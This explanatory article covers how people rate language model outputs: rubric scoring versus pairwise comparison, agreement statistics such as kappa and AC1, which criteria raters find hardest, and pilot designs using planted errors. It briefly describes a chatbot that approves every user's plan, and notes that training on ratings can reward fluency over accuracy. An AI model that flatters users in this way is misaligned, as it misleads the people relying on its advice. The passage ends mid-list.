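# Which qualities of language model outputs human evaluators find hardest to judge, and how to measure them better

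## How people score a language model's answers

A language model is a program that generates text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. When a question has one short correct answer, another program can check the reply. An essay, a legal memo or a piece of advice has no answer key. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) noted in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* that the automatic metrics researchers had devised for free text matched human judgement poorly. Developers and researchers therefore pay people to read the outputs and record their judgements, a practice called human evaluation.

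A rater is anyone who scores outputs, whether a crowdworker, a trained annotator or an expert such as a lawyer. A criterion is a single quality that the rater scores. Elangovan and colleagues list four common ones: fluency, coherence, relevance and factual correctness. A rubric is the written rule for scoring a criterion. The protocol is the whole procedure, including what raters see, what they may look up and the method for combining their scores.

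### From a prompt to an average

*Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva et al., 2025) describes a benchmark for Russian-language models. Experts wrote 2,100 prompts of 35 types, with every text written from scratch so that no model could have been trained on it. Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a news article. The type of task and the style of the text determine which of 66 criteria apply to the model's summary. Some criteria apply to any text, others only to journalism or only to summaries.

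Each criterion has its own rubric. Most rubrics use a scale of 0 (inadequate), 1 (acceptable) and 2 (excellent), but those for major violations allow only yes or no. For example, a rubric for covering the main points might give 0 to a summary that omits the article's central claim, 1 to a summary that includes the claim but lacks something else the reader needs, and 2 to a summary with no important gap. An expert reads the article and the summary, then assigns a score. The model's published score is the mean across criteria and answers.

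Averaging the grades into one score can hide large differences between tasks. In the benchmark's results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, has an overall mean of 1.542 against 1.553 for the human baseline, but on problem-solving tasks it scored 1.070 and the humans 1.701. Averaging also assumes that the steps between grades are equal. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, advise against averaging ordered grades at all, because nobody knows whether this is true. A mean of 1 can also come from a model whose answers are all acceptable or from one whose answers are half excellent and half useless. Martynov and colleagues average anyway, and observe that three grades seem to be enough to rank the models correctly. The mean may be enough for ranking, but readers who care about the bad answers also need the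 share of 0s.

### Absolute scores and pairwise comparison

The procedure above is absolute scoring, in which the rater places each output, by itself, on a fixed scale. The scale differs between evaluations. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes the familiar ratings from 1 to 5. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian university entrance questions, has graders answer yes or no for each item of a rubric. Some legal rubrics add points for substance and subtract points for invented facts.

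In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) describes a typical protocol. Raters saw a user's query and two interfaces generated for it by different methods. They chose the first, the second or a tie on each of seven criteria and on overall quality. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice determined the result. An evaluator can turn such choices into a ranking by counting each system's wins or by fitting a Bradley–Terry model. That model assigns each output a strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Elangovan and colleagues recommend shuffling which system appears first, since what a rater reads first can affect how they judge the rest.

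In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed that people tell two things apart more reliably than they assign a value to one thing alone. This is an argument for asking raters to compare outputs. Raters who compare also don't need their own stable idea of what a score of 4 means. The argument for rubrics is that they record why an output received its score.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests rubric scoring against pairwise comparison. Each method defines quality in its own way, so neither can be used to decide which works better. The researchers therefore built known quality differences into the outputs. For each of 30 legal tasks, they instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write at an excellent, good or intermediate level of analytical depth, precision, completeness and three similar qualities. Then 51 practising lawyers judged the outputs, switching methods from one task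 to the next. Each lawyer scored three outputs with an expert-written rubric on one task and compared the same kind of outputs in pairs on another.

Comparison recovered the intended order much better than rubrics did. When the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgements on a task, the resulting order had an average rank correlation with the intended one of 0.908 under comparison and 0.150 under rubrics, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The gap was smaller for individual judgements, because pooling lets individual errors cancel. The higher-level output won 66.9% of the time under comparison and 54.2% under rubrics, where guessing would give 50%. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a rubric score. Rubrics did worse partly because they were coarse. When Yang and colleagues compared outputs of different levels on single criteria, about three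 quarters of the comparisons were ties.

The better outputs were also longer, which seriously complicates this result. The researchers had lawyers return for 300 further comparisons in which the weaker output had been regenerated to be the longer one, and estimated that about 66% of the original advantage over guessing was associated with length. If that share held throughout, roughly 6 of the 17 percentage points above chance would remain, not far from the rubrics' 4, and the rubric scores may also partly reflect length. This doesn't prove bias, since a thorough legal memo does need more words, but it makes the 0.908 weaker evidence for comparison than it first appears. The study also tested only one set of rubrics, and better ones might have done better.

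### What the ratings are for

The choice between the methods depends partly on the use. Ranking models requires only an order, and both methods produce one.

Developers also use ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect pairwise choices, train a second model to predict them, and adjust the language model to produce answers the second model scores highly. More recently, researchers have derived the training signal from rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) combines the two methods by using 5,651 expert-labelled comparisons to train a model that writes rubrics for research reports. In training, a consistent error by raters does more harm than a random one because the model learns it. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) argue that a single preference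 scale mixes several qualities, which leads raters, and then the models trained on their ratings, to favour fluency over factual accuracy.

The third use is deciding whether to release a new version. Developers check whether it has become worse at anything, which is called regression testing. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* rates human evaluation as highly suitable for this, at a typical cost of $1,000 or more per thousand items and a delay of days. Pairwise comparison alone is a poor basis for the decision, because a new model can beat the old one in 60% of comparisons while both give dangerous advice. Finding that problem requires scoring the answers against an absolute standard.

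### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated measurement gives the same result. Validity is how well a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure, and scores can easily be reliable without being valid.

Suppose a prompt asks why European summers are warm, and the answer explains clearly and confidently that the Earth is closer to the Sun in those months. Three raters, who aren't allowed to look anything up, each give it 2 out of 2 for factual accuracy, and they give it the same score a week later. The scores are highly reliable, but they are all wrong because the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, and summer warmth comes from the tilt of its axis. Adding raters who share the misconception would make the wrong score look more trustworthy.

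Agreement among raters is evidence of reliability but only weak evidence of validity. Yang and colleagues make the same point about both scoring methods, noting that raters may agree because they rely on the same surface cues, which are only loosely related to quality. Checking validity requires a standard outside the ratings, such as a reference work, a test or a known order of quality like the one the lawyers faced. Much free text has no such standard, which is one reason published evaluations rely so heavily on agreement.

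Agreement still matters, because scores that scatter at random cannot track anything. Some of the scatter lies within a single person. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval, and note that ratings in the middle of a scale are less stable than extreme ones. Other disagreement is no error at all. Saphra and colleagues stress that raters may simply hold different and defensible views of what makes a text good. (Measurement theory offers ways to separate these sources.)

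### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of outputs to which two raters give the same score. Its weakness is that raters sometimes agree by chance, especially when there are few categories. If two raters each approve a random 90% of answers, they will still agree on about 82%.

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this. Let *a* be the raw agreement, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of answers that the first and the second rater mark as faulty. Then

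kappa = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *e* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

The term *e* is the agreement to expect from two raters who mark faults at these rates independently of each other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance and negative below that. The statistician Kilem Gwet later proposed an alternative, AC1, with the same outer form and a different chance term:

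AC1 = (*a* − *g*) / (1 − *g*), where *g* = 2*q*(1 − *q*) and *q* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / 2.

Krippendorff's alpha, a third coefficient, corrects for chance in nearly the same way as kappa but also works with more than two raters, ordered scales and missing ratings.

Now take 100 answers, most of them sound, which two raters check for faults.

| | Second rater: sound | Second rater: faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
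| First rater: sound | 94 | 3 | 97 |
| First rater: faulty | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

Raw agreement is (94 + 1) / 100 = 0.95. For kappa, *e* = 0.03 × 0.04 + 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.9324, so kappa = (0.95 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324), or about 0.26. For AC1, *q* = 0.035 and *g* = 2 × 0.035 × 0.965 = 0.0676, so AC1 = (0.95 − 0.0676) / (1 − 0.0676), or about 0.95. AC1 is more than three times as large as kappa for the same ratings.

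This happens because faults are rare, which raises kappa's estimate of chance agreement and lowers AC1's. Under kappa, raters who call 97% and 96% of answers sound would agree about 93% of the time by chance, which leaves only 7 points for agreement beyond chance. Honda and Ohyama (2020) describe the different model behind AC1 in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. In that model, a rater who cannot decide chooses between the two categories at random, and whenever at least one rater does this, the two agree half the time. How often this happens cannot be observed, so Gwet estimates it from the balance of the categories, as 4*q*(1 − *q*). This equals 1 when sound and faulty answers are equally common and approaches 0 when either is rare. In the example it is about 14% of answers, so the estimated chance agreement is half that, about 7%.

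Whether kappa or AC1 gives the better picture depends on how the raters came to mark 94 answers as sound, which the table of counts doesn't show. If they checked each answer carefully, those agreements are real and kappa discards most of them, but if they approved whatever read well, AC1 credits them for agreement that didn't come from checking. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), including Gwet, favour AC1 in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* because it stays close to raw agreement when a category is rare. Vach and Gerke (2023) argue in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that this stability is the defect. They show that when two raters mark answers as sound at the same rate, *g* is the probability that independent raters disagree, so AC1 subtracts an expected disagreement from an observed agreement.

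A few cases show how the coefficients behave. The first is a textbook example from AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, in which the two categories are about equally common. The third, from Vach and Gerke, is equivalent to two raters who each flag 10 of 100 answers, with none flagged by both. The last uses real data from two clinicians who diagnosed antisocial personality disorder in 19 patients.

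| Case | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced categories (AgreeStat) | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Rare faults, as worked above | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| No shared fault (Vach and Gerke) | 0.80 | −0.11 | 0.76 |
| Rare diagnosis (Wongpakaran and colleagues) | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.87 |

The third row seems the most informative for anyone who uses raters to catch faults, because AC1 is 0.76 even though the raters did not agree on a single fault. In the worked example, two raters who flagged 3 and 4 answers at random would on average reach an AC1 of about 0.93, so the observed 0.95 is hardly evidence that they recognise the same faults. Kappa comes closer to measuring whether they do, but one answer can change it considerably. If the raters had agreed on two faults and 93 sound answers, with the same five disagreements, kappa would have risen from 0.26 to 0.42.

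Values from different coefficients are therefore not comparable, as Geijer and colleagues state for kappa and AC1. The verbal labels that many papers attach to these values, from "slight" to "almost perfect", are not comparable across coefficients either. The statisticians Landis and Koch devised the labels for kappa, and applying them to AC1 would change the agreement in the worked example from "fair" to "almost perfect".

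Kappas from two studies should be compared with care when the categories are not equally common in both. The two human graders in *BLUEX v2* had a raw agreement of 94.5%, nearly the same as in the worked example, and a kappa of 0.82. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.69, which fits a rarer category that holds nearly a fifth of the judgements, compared with a thirtieth in the worked example. Readers can see such differences if the evaluator names the coefficient and prints the four counts beside it. In the worked example, the counts would show that the raters flagged six answers between them and that both flagged only one of these.

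## Which criteria raters find hardest

Raters for the Russian-language benchmark described above, which Martynov and colleagues call POLLUX, reported which criteria they found hardest. They judged more than 50,000 answers from seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They gave more than 400,000 scores and had to explain each one in writing.

Ten expert panels covered fields such as literature, law, translation and programming. An eleventh panel, called the crowd, stood in for ordinary users and scored things such as formatting and naturalness. Before starting, raters studied worked examples, including texts that were hard to score, and then took an exam. They passed if their scores matched a supervisor's reference answers at a coefficient of 0.7. They probably disagreed less than raters without this training and screening would.

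### What the raters reported

In the survey, 89 annotators named up to three criteria each as the most important, the easiest to judge and the hardest to judge. Martynov and colleagues conclude that the easy criteria have visible signs in the text, and the important ones concern reliability and whether the answer serves its purpose. They add that "the most essential evaluation dimensions often present the greatest measurement challenges", and suggest special protocols, several raters or objective metrics for those criteria.

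If this is right, an average across criteria has a serious weakness, because the criteria measured most precisely would tend to matter least. But the survey is fairly weak evidence for the claim, since the researchers report no test of whether the criteria that raters called important were also the ones they called hard.

The two lists could also overlap even if importance and difficulty are unrelated, because more annotators score some criteria than others. All the panels scored usefulness and general impression, but only the literature panel scored the metre of a poem. Suppose 10 of the 89 annotators score poetry and all 10 find metre hard, while a quarter of all annotators find usefulness hard. Usefulness would then get about 22 mentions and metre 10, although metre is much harder for the people who judge it. Criteria that everyone scores also tend to get more mentions as important, so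 they will tend to appear on both lists.

Raters can also mean at least two things by "hard". An annotator writing for Toloka, a company that supplies raters, describes comparing pairs of answers on several criteria. Judging truthfulness required checking the models' claims and providing sources, but the annotator considered it objective. Judging overall quality required no research but was "almost entirely subjective", because annotators had to decide for themselves what mattered most. A rater could reasonably call either one the hardest. More time and better sources would help with truthfulness but do little for overall quality.

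Raters also can't report a difficulty they don't notice. The three raters who accepted the wrong explanation of summer in the earlier example would probably have called factual accuracy easy to judge.

The expert panels' written comments on POLLUX are in some ways more useful than the survey because they cover particular fields. The science panel acknowledged that scores depended partly on the rater's knowledge, and the panel for science and mathematics problems said much the same about its detailed criteria. The journalists saw a weakness in applying standard criteria across different styles of writing. The legal and business panel reported no such trouble and noted that official documents follow conventions that change little over time. This suggests that the same criterion can be hard to judge in one field and manageable in another, which a survey pooled across panels would not show.

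### Where the scores diverged

Martynov and colleagues also report an "average confidence" for each criterion. In crowdsourced labelling, confidence usually means the share of raters who chose the final score. The calculations below assume this meaning and would not hold if the researchers gave some raters' votes more weight than others.

The confidence figures make agreement look higher than it was. When two raters disagree, each grade has half the votes, so confidence cannot fall below 0.5. Raw agreement between two raters is therefore twice the confidence minus 1. The 0.76 for creativity means that two raters gave the same grade to about 52% of answers, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three grades at random.

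The number of raters per criterion also varied, from two to five, which makes the figures hard to compare. With random picks among three grades, average confidence would be 0.67 for two raters, 0.63 for three and 0.56 for five. Let *c* be the published confidence and *r* the value for random picks. Then

rescaled confidence = (*c* − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

which is 0 for random scoring and 1 for perfect agreement. The table applies this to 13 of the 66 criteria.

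| Criterion | Published confidence | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of excessive repetition | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Safety | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Consistency with real-world facts | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Rhyme quality | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Naturalness | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ingenuity | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Operability of code | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Literacy | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Usefulness | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| General impression | 0.71 | 0.35 |
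| Depth of elaboration | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Creativity | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Expressive and coherent dialogue | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In the published column, general impression and usefulness are the lowest of the 66 criteria. Rescaling moves them slightly above depth, creativity and dialogue. The differences among these five are small, so it seems safer to place them all at the bottom than to rank them. The two overall criteria, general impression and usefulness, may be at a disadvantage because experts and ordinary users both scored them and may have wanted different things.

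The literature panel gives the cleanest comparison because the same pool of people scored several criteria, with two raters each. Confidence was 0.90 for both rhyme and metre, 0.78 for dramaturgy and 0.75 for dialogue. A reader can count syllables and hear rhymes, but judging whether a scene works requires an opinion about the whole. This fits the survey's conclusion that criteria with visible signs are easier to judge.

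Other figures fit it less well. Literacy has rules that anyone can look up, and professional editors scored it, yet its confidence is only 0.83. One possible reason is that the editing panel gives an answer 2 for no errors, 1 for one error and 0 for two, so an editor who overlooks a single comma gives a different grade from one who sees it. Raters can usually check whether code works by running it, but operability reached only 0.84. Code cleanliness, which sounds more like a matter of taste, has a confidence of 1.0, as do the optimality and sufficiency of a solution. Independent judgements are unlikely to agree perfectly on such criteria, so these figures are weak evidence that the criteria are easy to judge.

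A criterion's name is also a poor indicator of how hard it is to judge. Ingenuity and creativity sound nearly the same, but their confidence differs by 0.11. POLLUX has three versions of factual accuracy, with confidence of 0.93 for consistency with real-world facts, 0.90 for scientific credibility and factual accuracy, and 0.82 for factual accuracy in translation. To interpret a claim that raters agree well or badly on factual accuracy, readers need to know what kind of text the raters judged and what the rubric's instructions were.

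### Why high agreement does not make a criterion easy

The confidence of 0.93 for real-world facts may be high only because raters rarely marked an answer down, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that factual accuracy is among the hardest things to judge. Two raters would also reach 0.93 if each gave the top grade to a random 92% of answers and the middle grade to the rest. Rescaling doesn't remove this problem, because it assumes that all three grades are equally common. Correcting for it requires the distribution of grades for each criterion.

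The same applies to repetition and safety. Modern models seldom repeat themselves at length, so a rater who never looks for repetition will usually agree with one who does. This probably doesn't matter much for repetition, since a repeated paragraph is hard to miss. But raters can easily overlook a false date in a fluent paragraph, and two raters will agree if they both overlook it.

Raters' knowledge matters here too. The question-answering panel, one of three that scored scientific credibility and factual accuracy, included a head chef, a preschool teacher, a lawyer and several data annotators. They had passed the exam, and raters in POLLUX sometimes had an expert's answer to compare with, but raters with these backgrounds could easily share a misconception about science.

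Raters can also agree often because they miss real differences, which may explain the many ties on single criteria in *JudgmentBench*. But the two graders in *BLUEX v2*, who worked through a rubric item by item, agreed well on content even after correction for chance. Raters seem to agree much more easily on correctness when someone has worked out in advance what a correct answer must contain.

Another POLLUX result suggests some caution about its scores in general. Martynov and colleagues report that no two criteria had a rank correlation above 0.13 on the same answers, which they take as a sign that the criteria don't overlap. Raters may have kept the criteria apart, but one would expect useful answers to make a better general impression, so a correlation of at most 0.13 between usefulness and general impression is surprisingly low. Random error in the scores pushes correlations towards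 zero, and so does a criterion on which nearly every answer gets the same grade.

POLLUX therefore supports part of the survey's conclusion. Raters disagree most about depth, creativity, usefulness and overall quality, which many users presumably care about. The figures don't show that important criteria are harder to judge in general, or whether raters agree on factual accuracy because it is easy to judge or because they missed the same errors. They also come from one project in one language, where many of the raters were editors or journalists and the models dated from 2024. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, so raters have to find subtler ones.

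### Finding the hard criteria in a pilot

Anyone planning an evaluation can run a pilot of a few hours per rater to find out which criteria are hard for their own raters and texts. The pilot should compare four signs of difficulty, since any one of them can mislead when used alone: how hard raters say each criterion is, how much they disagree, how long they take and how many planted errors they miss.

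Planted errors take the most work to prepare and are probably the most informative. Each is a known fault that raters either find or miss, which POLLUX lacks. One workable design for four criteria starts with 30 good answers that an expert has checked and corrected. The expert makes four flawed copies of each answer, one per criterion, each with a single flaw that affects only that criterion. For factual accuracy, the flaw might be a wrong date. For depth, the expert could replace a step of the argument with a restatement of the previous one. The copies should be about as long as the original, since raters may otherwise react to length.

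Each answer now has five versions, one sound and four flawed. Ten raters work in five pairs, and the two members of a pair score separately. Each pair sees only one version of each answer, and the versions rotate so that each pair sees six of each kind. Raters therefore can't spot a flaw by comparing two versions of an answer, and every version gets two independent scores. The raters should know that some answers contain errors, as in any evaluation, but not which answers or what kind of errors.

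The evaluator then needs two rates for each criterion: how often raters marked down the copies with that flaw, and how often they marked down the sound copies. The second rate matters because a rater who marks everything down will catch every error. Suppose raters mark down 60% of the copies with a factual error and 20% of the sound ones. Their ability to detect the error is the difference, 40 percentage points. With 30 copies of each kind, and counting each copy once because its two scores are not fully independent, the standard error is

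√(0.6 × 0.4 / 30 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 30) ≈ 0.115,

so the 95% interval runs from about 17 to 63 points. A pilot of this size can tell a very hard criterion from a very easy one. It can't rank criteria that are close together.

A lower score should count as detecting a flaw only if the rater identifies that flaw, since raters sometimes mark down a flawed answer for another reason. Toloka's annotators wrote two or three sentences to justify each choice. A list of error types is quicker to fill in and easier to count than written reasons. In *REPA*, Pugachev, Fenogenova and colleagues had people compare pairs of answers to 1,000 Russian queries on ten error types and give an overall preference.

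This method is less suitable for creativity. An expert can replace a fresh image with a cliché, but a rater who prefers the cliché is not wrong in the way that a rater who accepts a false date is. For criteria like this, a missed "error" may show only that the rater and the expert have different tastes.

The evaluator should measure disagreement on ordinary outputs, because planted errors make faults more common than they will be in the real evaluation. All ten raters could score the same 20 unaltered answers from the models under test. The same number of raters should score every criterion, and the evaluator should report the counts of each grade along with raw agreement and a chance-corrected coefficient. If almost every answer gets the top grade on a criterion, the 20 answers provide little evidence about how hard it is to judge, and the evaluator has to rely on the planted errors instead.

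If the screen shows all the criteria together, nobody can tell how long raters spent on each one. If it shows them one by one, the time recorded for the first will include reading the answer. It is better to let raters read the answer first, start the clock when they open a criterion, and vary the order of the criteria. The median time is a better summary than the mean, since some raters will leave a screen open during a break. A long time suggests difficulty, but a short time may mean either that the judgement was easy or that the rater skipped necessary checks.

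To collect raters' own reports of difficulty, the evaluator should ask every rater about every criterion they scored, which avoids the problem with counting mentions. The questions should cover both how much work the criterion took and whether another careful rater could reasonably have given a different score. The Toloka annotator would have answered these very differently for truthfulness and for overall quality.

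The following results are invented, but they show how the signs can point in different directions.

| Criterion | Raters who call it hard | Raw agreement | Median time | Flawed copies marked down | Sound copies marked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0 of 10 | 0.95 | 5 seconds | 97% | 3% |
| Literacy | 3 of 10 | 0.75 | 40 seconds | 70% | 10% |
| Factual accuracy | 2 of 10 | 0.90 | 15 seconds | 30% | 10% |
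| Depth | 8 of 10 | 0.50 | 60 seconds | 67% | 37% |

Repetition is easy to judge on every measure. Depth is hard, and the raters know it. They take a minute, disagree about half the answers and mark down more than a third of the sound copies. Raters catch few of the factual errors, even though factual accuracy looks easy in the first three columns of results, where they seldom complain about it, agree with each other and finish quickly. They spend 15 seconds, which is hardly enough to look anything up, so they are probably scoring how plausible the answer sounds. An evaluator who relied on a survey and an agreement figure would trust these scores more than those for literacy, where raters disagree more often but find most of the errors.

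The difference between flawed and sound copies is 20 points for factual accuracy and 30 for depth. The pilot shows that both are much harder to judge than repetition, but not which of the two is harder, because with 30 copies of each kind the uncertainty is at least 20 points either way.

A pilot can also test the claim that the most important criteria are the hardest to judge, provided that someone other than the raters judges importance. Users of the system could rank the criteria by importance before scoring starts, and the evaluator could compare their ranking with the detection rates. This test needs more than four criteria, and even with eight, the rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to pass the usual 5% threshold, so a single pilot would confirm only a very strong link.

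## Why a criterion is hard, and how to find the cause

A pilot can show that raters miss most factual errors and often misjudge depth, but not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. Raters who miss errors because they aren't allowed to look anything up need a search engine. If they disagree about depth because the rubric doesn't define it, a search engine will slow them down without resolving the disagreement.

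### Five causes and their tests

Sometimes a criterion is hard to judge because the evidence lies outside the text. If an answer says that a museum opens on Mondays, raters can't verify this by reading the answer carefully, but they can check the museum's website. To test whether missing evidence is the cause, the evaluator can let some raters search. Searching takes time, and extra time may help by itself, so the evaluator also needs a group with the same extra time and no search. Suppose raters catch 30% of planted factual errors under the usual protocol, 35% with five more minutes per answer, and 70% with five more minutes and a search engine. Most of the improvement then comes from the evidence rather than the extra time.

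Other judgements can be made from the text alone but take skill or time that the rater lacks. A proof may contain one invalid step, or clause 14 of a contract may cancel the protection that clause 3 gives. If the raters lack skill, experts working under the same rubric and time limit will catch many more planted errors. If they lack time, the same raters will improve when given more.

This comparison should use planted errors rather than average scores, because experts also want different things from an answer than ordinary users do. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked dietitians, mathematics educators and ordinary users to write criteria for judging answers in those two fields. For advice about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted products with less than 20% of the recommended daily value of added sugar and at least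 10% of the values for fibre and protein. One user wanted the answer to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. An expert's low score may therefore reflect a different standard rather than an error that other raters missed.

A criterion can be hard to judge because evaluators hold different standards or because nobody has defined it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool for writing automatic checks of a model's output. The model had to list the people, companies and other entities named in tweets, and all nine wanted no hashtags in the list. One participant wanted "#Nike" left out entirely, while another wanted to keep "Nike" and remove only the symbol.

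To test for this cause, the evaluator rewrites the definition, adds borderline examples and has raters score new answers of the same kind. If agreement rises, the wording was probably at fault. If raters understand the new rule and still think it is wrong, they hold different standards, and a new definition can only decide whose standard to use. Having each rater score the same answers again after a week or two also helps. If a rater repeats her own scores but differs from her colleagues, she has her own standard. If she can't repeat them, she probably hasn't settled on one. Agreement can also rise after a rewrite because the new definition describes something easier to judge than the original quality. For example, if the rubric defined depth as giving at least three reasons, raters would agree very well but would no longer be measuring depth.

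A quality may also show only across many answers or after people use them. A chatbot that tells a user that his plan to leave his job is sensible may be giving good advice. But if it approves of every plan, including opposite plans from people in the same situation, it is merely agreeing with users, and no single answer reveals this. Researchers can test for this by showing raters such answers as a set and comparing their verdict with the scores for single answers. To test usefulness, they can have people act on the answers and measure the results. Saphra and colleagues point to machine translation, where researchers have counted the edits a translator had to make to the output or tested whether readers could answer questions about the translated text. If scores for single answers barely predict results like these, reading single answers more carefully is unlikely to help.

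Finally, raters may score a surface feature, such as length, headings or an assertive tone, instead of the quality they were asked to judge. Researchers can test for this by changing the feature while keeping the quality fixed. For example, an editor could write longer copies of 30 answers, making the same points in 40% more words. Raters could then score the originals and the copies for depth, with no rater seeing both versions of an answer. If the longer copies score higher, the raters are partly scoring length.

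Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the condition that such scores violate, which statisticians call measurement invariance. Let *X* be the score, *ξ* the true quality and *g* a group of answers, such as the long ones. Invariance requires

*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*),

which means that answers of equal quality have the same distribution of scores in every group. Sühr and colleagues model a score as *X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*, where *α* is a constant bias, *λ* is how strongly the score responds to quality and *ε* is noise. If *λ* is the same for long and short answers, the average difference between the two versions estimates how much *α* rises with length. Their own concern is with tests designed for people and then given to language models, but the same argument applies to rubrics. A rubric that worked on the answers of older models may need checking again on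 those of newer ones.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence lies outside the text | Allow search, with a control group that gets only the extra time | Search raises detection much more than time does | Sources, search, reference answers |
| Rater lacks skill or time | Substitute experts; separately, give the same raters more time | Experts, or the raters with more time, catch more planted errors | Experts, longer sessions, shorter passages to check |
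| Criterion is undefined or standards differ | Rewrite the definition; have the same raters score again | Agreement rises, or raters repeat their own scores but not each other's | Clearer rubric, or separate results for each group of raters |
| Quality shows only over many answers or after use | Score sets of answers; have people act on them | Scores for single answers don't predict these results | Rating of sets, user trials, follow-up |
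| Surface features stand in for the quality | Change length, format or tone and keep the content | Scores move although the quality has not | Matched length and format, scores that cite specific passages |

These causes often occur together, and raters may rely on surface features because of the other causes. A rater who can't check a date still has to enter a score, so they judge the sentence by how well it reads. To find out whether this is happening, the evaluator can repeat the length test and let raters search. If the longer copies lose most of their advantage, giving raters better access to evidence will help more than warning them about length.

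### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists have studied a similar problem among shoppers. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* restates a distinction he drew in 1970. Buyers can judge search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before purchase, but they can judge experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only afterwards. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which are expensive to judge even after purchase.

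Car repair is the standard example of a credence good. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a car that needs only an engine adjustment. If the mechanic replaces the whole engine instead, the car runs just as well, so the customer can't tell that the new engine was unnecessary. Someone who asks a model to fix a crashing program can be in the same position. If the model rewrites half the program and it then runs, a user who doesn't read code can't tell whether changing one line would have been enough, or whether the new version has a security flaw.

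*The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) proposed applying the classification to single qualities rather than whole products. This works better because one answer can have qualities of every kind. In a recipe, the layout is a search quality, the taste of the dish is an experience quality, and the claim that the dish lowers cholesterol is a credence quality for nearly everyone who cooks it.

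The category also depends on who is judging. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a patient with medical training may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary, and so may face no credence problem. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This fits the test that substitutes experts, since a lawyer may be able to check a legal argument that a crowdworker has to take on trust.

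The analogy is weaker in other respects. A shopper eventually eats the tuna, but a rater moves on to the next answer without cooking the recipe or following the travel plan. Under an ordinary protocol, experience qualities are therefore almost as hidden from raters as credence qualities, although the evaluator can change this by having people use the answers. The classification also helps little with undefined criteria. Economists can usually assume that buyers know what they like, but a rater scores on behalf of other people and needs to know what those people want.

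Nelson's theory of advertising suggests why surface features mislead raters. Buyers who can't inspect a product's quality look for indirect signs of it. He argues that heavy advertising is a fairly good sign, because a company gains more from attracting new buyers if they like the product enough to buy it again. Raters who judge accuracy by fluency also rely on an indirect sign, but no similar incentive keeps fluency a reliable sign of accuracy. It becomes a worse guide once developers train models on these ratings.

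### From a concept to a score

Of the five causes, an undefined criterion is probably the one evaluators can do most about before rating starts. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a four-level framework from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure contested ideas such as democracy. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that connects the word to observable things. The measurement instruments are the means of observing them, including the raters, their guidelines and the rule for combining scores. The measurements are the resulting scores.

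Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers tend to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. For example, Saphra and colleagues describe how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked annotators in 2022 to judge how helpful a text was, with little guidance, on the grounds that vague instructions leave room for varied preferences. This is reasonable if the goal is to learn what annotators prefer, but each annotator has to decide what helpfulness means, and readers of the scores can't tell what they decided.

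The following example takes helpfulness through the framework for an assistant that answers customers' questions about a piece of software. The background concept includes solving the problem, saving time, being polite, teaching the customer something and admitting when there is no solution. The company has to choose among these, and it might settle on this definition: an answer is helpful if it enables the customer to solve the problem without further help. Four things would then be worth observing:

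- whether the answer addresses the problem that the customer described
- whether its steps work on the customer's version of the software
- whether a customer without technical training can follow them
- whether it gives a warning before any step that deletes data

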